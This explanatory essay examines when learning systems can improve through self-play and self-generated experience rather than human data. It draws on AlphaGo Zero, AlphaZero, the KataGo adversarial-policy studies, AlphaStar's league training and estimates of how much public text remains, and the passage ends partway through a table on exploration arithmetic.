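# When learning from self-generated experience stops needing human data

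## What human data does for a learning system

Machine-learning systems learn from data, which comes from two main sources. One is the record of what people have done, such as books, web pages, archives of games, driving logs and worked proofs. The other is self-generated experience, meaning the games a system plays, the proofs it attempts or the programs it writes and runs, together with the feedback on each attempt. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start by learning from trillions of words of human writing. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned from its own games, starting with the rules and random moves. Developers would like more systems to learn this way, because the human record is finite and a system can produce experience for as long as someone pays for the computers.

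Systems can learn without human data more easily on some tasks than on others. Understanding what human data contributes helps explain which properties of a task make the difference. People's writing carries their habits and preferences along with their knowledge, so human data may affect a system's values as well as its skills. A system's values are its stable tendencies, as shown in its behaviour, to favour some actions and outcomes over others.

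### Training a noughts-and-crosses player

A program that plays noughts and crosses needs a policy. This is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes the position on the board and gives each possible move a probability. Training changes those probabilities.

In imitation learning, the trainer collects demonstrations, such as the records of 1,000 games between people, and trains the policy to predict each move. If people opened in the centre in 600 games, in a corner in 300 and on an edge in 100, the policy learns to open in those places with probabilities near 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It copies the players' blunders as well as their good moves, because nothing in the training marks a move as a blunder. Pretraining a language model is the same procedure on a much larger scale, with the model predicting the next word of a text instead of the next move. A language model that has had only this pretraining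 is called a base model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need records of human play. After each game, the program receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). It then becomes more likely to make moves that tend to precede wins. Something outside the program, called a checker here, has to produce the reward. For noughts and crosses, the checker is a few lines of code that look for three in a row. For mathematics, it can be a proof assistant, which verifies every step of a formal proof, and for software, it can be a suite of tests. The program also needs exploration, which means trying moves it does not currently favour, or it will never find better ones.

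The learner needs an opponent, and people play slowly. In self-play, copies of the program play each other, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner. The term also covers setups in which one copy, the proposer, invents problems and another, the solver, attempts them.

Synthetic data means training examples that a model or program wrote. Once the noughts-and-crosses player is good, it could write a million games for a second program to imitate. That second program never receives a reward, and the games it learns from don't change as it improves. In self-play, by contrast, the current policy plays each batch of games, and the checker scores each game when it ends.

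Many systems start with imitation and go on to RL, with a brake to stop the policy from drifting too far. The trainer keeps a fixed copy of the imitation policy as an anchor policy, π₀, and charges the learning policy, π, for departing from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) ), summed over the moves a.

Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this quantity, so a larger β keeps the program closer to human play. The best policy gives each move a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β ), where r(a) is the average reward the move earns. Suppose centre openings earn 0.2 against typical opponents, corners 0.5 and edges 0.1. With β at 0.5, the program still opens in the centre 49% of the time and in a corner 44%, although corners earn more. With β at 0.1, it picks a corner 90% of the time. A move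 that people never made has π₀ = 0 and keeps probability zero whatever it would have earned, so the penalty preserves bad human habits as well as good ones.

### Five jobs

In noughts and crosses, human records only give the program a starting behaviour, and it could easily learn without them. Two random players finish their games and one of them often wins, so RL has rewards to learn from at the start. By contrast, a program that types random characters will practically never produce working software, so it receives no reward and doesn't improve. Imitating human data gives it a starting policy that succeeds in at least a few attempts.

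Human data also supplies problems and ways to check answers. A board game needs no outside source of problems, because the starting position and the opponent's moves provide them. In mathematics, someone has to state a theorem worth proving, and in programming, someone has to say what the program is for. Where no fixed rules determine whether an answer is good, people provide the check by rating one reply above another or by writing an answer key or tests.

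A system cannot learn facts about the world, such as the side effects of a drug, by playing against itself, no matter how long it plays. A person or an instrument has to observe them first.

Finally, human data supplies conventions and goals. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if others follow it too. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everybody does it, and a fleet of cars that taught themselves in isolation would have no reason to settle on the local side. Like conventions, goals can't be determined by reasoning alone. Even in noughts and crosses, somebody decided that three in a row wins, and there is a reverse version where it loses.

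Systems described as using "no human data" can still rely on people for different jobs. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, promoted AlphaGo Zero's "zero use of human data" in a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017). This was accurate about game records, which the original AlphaGo had used to learn its starting behaviour, but the rules of Go, which people wrote, still supplied the problems, the check and the goal. DreamerV3, a later agent, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without watching anyone play. It received a point for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, so the reward supplied part of what demonstrations would have taught.

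*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, describes the training of DeepMind's theorem prover, AlphaProof. The system first saw around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof assistant. The human proofs were about 0.1% of the total, but that is little indication of how much the system needed them. The essay also cites the R1 work by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which replaced expert solutions in mathematics with the model's own attempts. That training began from a base model, which had already learned a good deal from human text. Any description of a method as "zero data" therefore needs to specify which use of human data was eliminated.

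### How much human text is left

The question is urgent because public human text looks scarce compared with the amount developers want to train on. The best-known estimate, now more than two years old, comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI. It put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is roughly 0.8 of an English word. The study gave an 80% chance that language models would be using all of this text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

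The date depended heavily on how developers train. If they sized models to get the most out of their training compute, they would use up the stock of text around 2028. Developers often prefer a smaller model trained on more text because it costs less to run. The stock would then run out by 2027 if they trained on five times the efficient amount of text, or by 2025 if they trained on a hundred times that amount. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on ten times the efficient amount.

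The same group forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It changed its mind because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied it again by two to five. The forecast moved to around 2028 because the group changed its method and its assumptions about what text is usable, so any single exhaustion date should be treated with some suspicion.

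willdepue's essay *A Stargate for Data*, which calls for a vast effort to collect more data, still used the 300 trillion figure in 2026. Public statements have become blunter. Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told a forum in Guangzhou in September that the publicly crawlable internet has already run out, according to 凤凰网's *杨红霞：Scaling Law未失效，互联网公开数据已耗尽致讨论减少* (2026), a Chinese news report. Her claim was an assertion rather than a measurement, as were similar earlier claims by Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes Musk's and Sutskever's claims as the wrong way to think about what is happening. The disagreement is partly over what to count. Villalobos and colleagues left out private messages, images and video, and Yang was speaking only of what a crawler can reach.

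Progress from human text can continue even if the stock of text is fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every pairing of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better collections, through wider scraping and better filtering, improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. Their largest runs used about a five-billionth of the compute that Villalobos and colleagues envisioned for 2028, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold at the frontier. Repeating the same text helps less. Tramel (2026), in lecture slides on synthetic pretraining data, says repetition starts to hurt at about four passes for a standard model and two for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token.

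Synthetic text is the obvious substitute for human text. When Villalobos and colleagues examined it in 2024, it had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. In these areas, answers can be checked well.

### The bet on experience

Silver and Sutton argue that learning systems need a new source of data. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and human data doesn't include theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They predict that learning from experience will become the main way systems improve, and that the amount of this experience will eventually far exceed the amount of human data. They also argue that a fixed procedure for producing synthetic data won't be enough, because the learner will outgrow it unless the data improves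 as the learner does.

Chatbots commonly learn from human raters who judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it limits performance, since a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action, such as exam results for a tutoring system or tensile strength in a simulator for a system that designs materials. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, rather than from an expert who judges the recipe. The person eating the cake is still supplying human data of a sort, and Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". They also include user feedback in their sketch of how to keep such agents on their users' goals.

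Silver and Sutton's essay says the field turned to human data because RL had mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft in simulators with precise rewards, but had not extended to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Human text gave language models the breadth that game-playing systems lacked. Silver and Sutton expect agents that act through computers and sensors to combine that breadth with the older systems' ability to make their own discoveries. This is a forecast, and the recent successes they rely on most, AlphaProof and R1, come from mathematics. They also acknowledge that agents can't gather experience in the physical world faster than events happen there, which limits how quickly they could learn from something like a drug trial.

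Silver has since built a company around the idea. Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The company chose Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

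Ineffable Intelligence's stated aim goes well beyond games. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia, the venture firm that co-led the funding round, describes a "superlearner" that learns everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to scientific discoveries: "No pre-training. No imitation." It suggests that the system might rediscover language and mathematics and then go further. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provides an amazing shortcut, and says systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable fuel. An investor's announcement is evidence of little beyond ambition. The plan as described does without human starting behaviour and human facts. It is less clear that it does without the other human contributions, because Huang and Lin place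 the agent "in a world built to teach it", and somebody has to build that world and decide what it rewards.

### Two objections from opposite directions

Sutton, who founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, takes a harder line on synthetic data than the joint essay did. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call it "a big mistake". They start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant updating. If that is right, the text a model writes can pass on only that model's approximation at the time of writing. The hypothesis also counts against simulators, so it is in tension with any plan to train an agent entirely inside a simulated world. It doesn't apply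 to noughts and crosses, because a simulator can reproduce the whole game.

According to willdepue, it is a mistake to hope to do without people's data. On this view, the obstacle to automating the economy with current methods is poor "data coverage", because workflows, edge cases and tacit knowledge sit in private files or in someone's head and never reached the web. A more efficient learning algorithm cannot recover information that its data does not contain. RL doesn't remove the need for people either, because it uses up hard, gradable tasks, many of them written by human experts, and developers are running short of those too. Spending on outside data vendors is already roughly $7 billion a year, and willdepue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030.

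The evidence offered is that models do worst where the web has least to teach them. With the same coverage, willdepue thinks, they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software. Perhaps they would. But software differs from legal advice in another way: a developer can run a program and see within seconds whether it passes its tests, and nothing comparable exists for a legal opinion. Thin coverage and weak checking tend to occur in the same places, so the pattern fits willdepue's explanation and Silver and Sutton's about equally well. Telling them apart takes tasks that have one without the other, and the tasks on which researchers have tried self-generated experience differ in several such respects:

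- Whether a policy that knows nothing ever earns a reward. Every random game of Go ends with a winner; a game of StarCraft involves thousands of actions before anyone wins.
- Whether the checker is exact, and whether passing it amounts to doing what people wanted. A proof assistant and a test suite differ on the second point.
- Where new problems come from once the learner has solved the old ones.
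- Whether the rules or the simulator contain every fact that success depends on.
- Whether the system has to work with partners who already follow conventions, as on a public road or in the cooperative card game Hanabi.
- How long one attempt takes, and what a failed one costs.
- Whether the task fixes its own goal. Chess does, once people have agreed on the rules. "Be a good assistant" does not.

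## Go, where rules and search are enough

On nearly every property in that list, Go suits a system that learns without human data. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and score the territory they control at the end. The rules fit on a page, and a computer can apply them without error.

DeepMind's first AlphaGo began by imitating human players. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that they wanted to drop that step because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. People have recorded millions of Go games, however, which made Go a good place to compare training with and without human games.

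### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points on the board and a pass). The second, v, forecasts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are noise at first.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, improve the network by wrapping it in a tree search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, at each point choosing the move a with the largest value of

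Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)), with the sum over all moves b.

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average forecast for the positions that followed. The constant k sets how much the search explores. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and the program picks its move from these probabilities, π.

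Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, but the search finds that A leads to positions worth −0.2 on average and B to positions worth +0.4. With k at 1.5, only about 70 of the 1,600 simulations go to A, so π gives A about 4% and B about 96%. Although both come from the same network, π is a better policy than p because judging a position after the next few moves is easier than foreseeing those moves at a glance. Where a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules also determine its score exactly.

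The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, on positions from recent games to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those that the search found. The third slightly penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. In the example, the second term is 1.17 before training and would fall to 0.17 if p matched π. The next search would then start by favouring B and could use its simulations to look further ahead.

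The second term is the loss from imitation learning, with the search in place of a human expert, except that the search improves whenever the network does. To keep the games varied, the program makes random noise a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search, and it samples the first 30 moves from π instead of always taking the most visited move. It switches to a new version of the network for self-play only if that version wins at least 55% of 400 test games against the best version so far.

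Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played without it. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games.

### With and without human games

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a policy network that first learned to predict expert moves and then improved by RL. Its successor, AlphaGo Master, used the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

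| Program | Start | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Same loop as AlphaGo Zero | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Random play | 4.9 million games, 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Random play | 29 million games, 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
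| AlphaZero | Random play | 140 million games, 13 days | Won 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

The 13 days and the 61% in the AlphaZero row come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018). An earlier version, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reported 21 million games of Go in 34 hours and a 60–40 score. The count of 140 million games comes from *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a computer-Go mailing list in which Yamashita asked whether the changed numbers were a typo. Both matches were against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, so neither shows that AlphaZero was stronger than the 40-day one. The training times are also a poor measure of computation, because AlphaZero used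 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games.

AlphaGo Master used handcrafted features as well as starting from human data, so its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero doesn't isolate the effect of that data. In a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues took a network of the same design as the smaller AlphaGo Zero and trained it to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They used the same kind of loss, with the human move in place of π. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of moves correctly, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play training. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

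Predicting human moves and playing well are different skills, though they overlap. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero predicted 51.3% of the professional moves, more than the weaker three-day version, without having trained on any of them. Part of the human-trained player's weakness may come from its training data, since the KGS games were amateur games. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network better predicted who would win professional games, but the errors they list are lower for AlphaGo Zero (0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network).

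AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long chains of forced captures that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Silver and colleagues estimated that training without human games took just a few hours longer.

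### Why people don't have to define good play

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, good play has a definition that doesn't depend on how anyone actually plays.

Call a complete plan for playing the game a strategy. Let u(σ, τ) be the first player's average result when she plays strategy σ and her opponent plays τ. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching. Now suppose that two groups learn the game in complete isolation, and that one arrives at the equilibrium (σ, τ) and the other at (σ′, τ′). Then

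u(σ, τ) ≥ u(σ′, τ) ≥ u(σ′, τ′).

The first inequality holds because σ is a best reply to τ. The second holds because τ′ is the opponent's best reply to σ′, so any other reply, including τ, leaves the first player at least as well off. Exchanging the two pairs gives

u(σ′, τ′) ≥ u(σ, τ′) ≥ u(σ, τ).

Both chains can hold only if all four results are equal. Their common value is called the value of the game. So σ earns the same against the strangers' τ′ as against the τ it trained with, and the equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

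A program that reached an equilibrium through self-play alone could therefore face any opponent, however unfamiliar its style, without its average result falling below the value of the game. Human games might help the program reach an equilibrium faster, but they don't affect whether its strategy is one. This guarantee doesn't hold in games with many incompatible equilibria, such as Diplomacy and Hanabi, or in driving, where success depends on human conventions. Even in Go, it only sets a minimum average result, and an equilibrium strategy may not be the best way to exploit a beginner's mistakes.

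AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi suggest that learning from self-play doesn't depend on several of Go's convenient properties. Silver and colleagues noted that Go suits their type of network unusually well because its rules are the same all over the board, concern neighbouring points, and don't change if someone rotates the board, and because every game is a win or a loss. Chess and shogi have rules that depend on position, pieces that act at long range, and draws. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, by 155 wins to 6 in 1,000 games, and won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo. The size of the games didn't prevent success either. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi about 10⁷¹, while the usual figure for Go is around 10¹⁷².

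The properties that the three games share are better candidates. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, suggested that the method might extend to any perfect-information game, meaning one in which both players can see everything. But perfect information is only part of it:

- The rules are exact. The search relies on them to work out the position after every move it considers, and with a slightly wrong set of rules it would get better at a slightly different game.
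- Simulation is cheap. If its games lasted about 200 moves, the three-day AlphaGo Zero ran more than 1.5 trillion simulations.
- Every game starts from the same position, so nobody has to supply fresh problems and practice begins where real games begin.
- Every game ends. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped when both players passed or after 722 moves, and the scoring rules then named a winner.
- The opponent is always about as good as the learner. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries only 0.08 bits on average.

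### How a closed loop can learn anything

Information theory also makes AlphaGo Zero's learning puzzling. Its training used the rules of Go, a learning algorithm and some random numbers, so a fairly short program with a stored random seed could regenerate every game it played and every weight in the final network. In Claude Shannon's theory, a deterministic computation f cannot add information to its input: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome. By this measure, millions of games of self-play added no information to what the short program already contained.

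Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer can compute without limit. For such an observer, the rules of Go already settle the best move in every position, and there is nothing left to learn. Real players and real networks cannot do that calculation. The authors therefore define the information in data X for an observer with a limited amount of computing time, T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within that time, they take the one, P*, that minimises

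|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ].

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second part is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The length of the winning program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, a measure of the structure that this observer can extract. The leftover bits are its time-bounded entropy, which is randomness as far as this observer can tell. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no long program predicts them better than a short one that calls every flip 50–50. A repeating string has almost none either, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Data has high epiplexity when a long program earns its length by predicting a great deal.

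Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The three rules they compared are almost equally short, but they gave very different results. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the output from random cells. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving throughout training, and they learned a large amount of structure. The computation had produced structure that a limited learner could learn, although it had added no information in Shannon's sense.

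Go is presumably closer to rule 54, though this is an analogy with the automata, not a measurement of AlphaGo Zero. One objection to the analogy is that AlphaGo Zero received the rules, and *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, warns that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. But the code helps only a learner that has enough compute to run it as far as necessary. Applying the rules to a single move is trivial, while working out from them who is winning a half-finished game takes a vast amount of play. The network stores the results of that play in a form it can use immediately.

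Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is useful. In Go, the scoring rules steer the network towards structure that helps it win. One of Shannon's limits still applies. If W is some fact about the outside world and X is the data a system already has, nothing the system computes from X can contain more information about W than X did. Self-play in Go works despite this limit only because everything worth knowing about winning follows from the rules, which is not true of facts such as a drug's side effects.

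### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

The equilibrium argument applies to a program that has reached an equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that a superhuman program can fall far short of one. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its response, but had no access to its weights.

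Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, a new adversary found a deeper flaw. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to recognise was in danger, and then captured the ring. This cyclic attack won about 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

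Yet even amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. Human experts learned to use the cyclic attack themselves, and the attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the adversary had never trained against.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's training: its developer had a small fraction of self-play games, at first 0.08%, start from hand-written positions that contained the dangerous rings. The researchers tested two versions trained this way. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that Go programs normally use, in case the flaw came from that type of network. They attacked each defended program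 with adversaries trained specifically against it.

| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The KataGo versions trained on hand-written positions held up well against the original cyclic adversary, and the adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. But as of mid-2024, every defended program still lost often to some new attack. These attacks were usually another version of the ring, except for the 91% result, where an unrelated trick got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

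Tseng and colleagues think the vision transformer's failure makes self-play a more likely cause. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo learns only from positions that copies of itself reach, and those copies share the same blind spots. If neither copy tries to capture a large ring, no game result will correct the network's mistaken evaluation of such rings as safe.

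None of the three defences properly tests whether human games would have closed the gap. A proper test would train two otherwise identical programs, one with human games and one without, and attack both with the same compute. There is some reason to think human games would help, because people see the danger easily and can explain it to a novice. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders late in its training, which suggests that self-play can miss things that people learn early. But a game record contains moves, not the reasoning that lets an amateur see that a ring is in danger, and large rings are probably rare in ordinary human games. The closest thing to a test is the set of hand-written positions, which KataGo's developer later extended with new examples that online players had found. Although this human data was aimed directly at the flaw, KataGo learned to beat the known attack without learning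 the general lesson. Ordinary game records would probably have taught it less.

More varied opponents look like a better remedy. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary from random weights with no human games, so self-generated experience was enough to find the weakness in KataGo's play. Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that maintain a population of strategies, or ways of finding attacks with less compute. The second would matter a good deal, because in their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

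## StarCraft, where random play does not find good strategies

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, put up buildings, research technologies and build armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Like Go, the game is two-player and zero-sum, with exact rules that a computer can simulate. Yet AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, relied heavily on records of human games.

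StarCraft gives a player many more options than Go. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the number of combinations at about 10²⁶ per step, compared with 362 moves in Go. This number overstates the difficulty, because many combinations have almost the same effect. But a game takes thousands of actions over about ten minutes, and the winner is known only at the end.

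Players also see only what is near their own units, so they have to guess what the opponent is building. Strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so there may be no army that is good against everything. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which used tree search to improve on the moves its network proposed, AlphaStar doesn't search, so it depends more on what it can learn from the results of its games.

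### Three uses of human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar by imitation, to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players, and then in 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

During RL, a KL penalty discouraged AlphaStar from moving far from the imitation policy, to help it explore. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so RL will push it back to ground units. Using aircraft well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. The penalty keeps aircraft in AlphaStar's play long enough for it to learn to use them.

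AlphaStar also practised strategies from the replays. The researchers summarised each replay by listing the first 20 buildings and units the player made and everything the player used during the game. In some training games, AlphaStar received one of these summaries and earned extra reward for matching it. The reward for the first 20 items depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. When AlphaStar later played against people, it was free to choose its own strategy.

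AlphaStar also kept some habits from the human data. Its interface let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it didn't seem to use this flexibility. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the influence of human play.

### A league of opponents

DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why cycles are a problem for self-play. If the current policy favours rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and eventually a later version returns to rock. Each version beats the last without any overall progress. A standard remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the learner plays against all of its past versions equally often. In theory, this converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In StarCraft it still didn't produce strong players, partly because the learner wasted many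 games on old versions it nearly always beat.

DeepMind's solution was a league of players. Its main agents, one for each of the game's three races, spent about a third of their games on ordinary self-play. For half of their games, they faced past players from the league, and the probability of meeting player B was proportional to

(1 − w)^p,

where w is the main agent's win rate against B and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose there are three past players, whom the agent beats 95%, 70% and 20% of the time. With p at 2, it would play 87% of these games against the third, 12% against the second and only 0.3% against the first.

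The league also contained exploiters. Some trained only against the main agents to find their weaknesses, while others looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Like the adversaries that beat KataGo, an exploiter didn't need to be good at the game in general. Exploiters regularly restarted from the imitation policy, so new strategies from human games kept entering the league.

In a smaller-scale test, plain self-play produced a strong player that forgot much of what it had learned. Its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept training against old opponents. Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' test rating from 1,540 to 1,824. After 44 days of full-scale training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving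 at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involving only main agents.

### Removing the human games

To measure what each use of human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions of AlphaStar and rated them against a fixed set of opponents. A bot that never acts is rated zero, so the ratings aren't comparable with those for Go. The Very Easy and Elite bots come with the game.

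| Player | Test rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Elite bot | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| RL from an imitation start | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was much weaker than the Very Easy bot. Imitation alone made it stronger than the Elite bot. RL from that starting point added only 84 points, and including the KL penalty added another 380. AlphaStar therefore needed to stay fairly close to human play while it learned, as well as start from a good policy.

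These results come from one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, with no exploiters and a limit of 10¹⁰ training steps. At the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report, each agent in the full league would have processed about 19 times as many steps. The test opponents had started from human play, so the ratings don't show how well the versions would do against entirely unfamiliar strategies. The researchers had also chosen the network's design for its performance at imitation.

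The version without human data was given no substitute for it, such as easier practice games or rewards for partial progress. The comparison therefore shows that this training method needed human data at this budget, but does not show that StarCraft requires it in principle. DeepMind made the stronger claim that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a league.

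### The arithmetic of exploration

Suppose a strategy works only if the player makes 20 particular choices, each from 10 options, and getting 19 of them right earns no reward. RL then has no reward to learn from until random play gets all 20 right, which has a probability of (1/10)²⁰, or once in 10²⁰ tries. Even if each of the 10¹⁰ steps in AlphaStar's test had been a complete try, the chance of a single success would have been about one in ten billion.

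A little guidance changes the numbers enormously:

| Guidance | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| None | 10²⁰ |
| A starting policy that makes each correct choice 50% of the time | About 1 million |
| A starting policy that makes each correct choice 80% of the time | 87 |
| A reward after every five correct choices | 400,000 |
| A reward after every correct choice | 200 |

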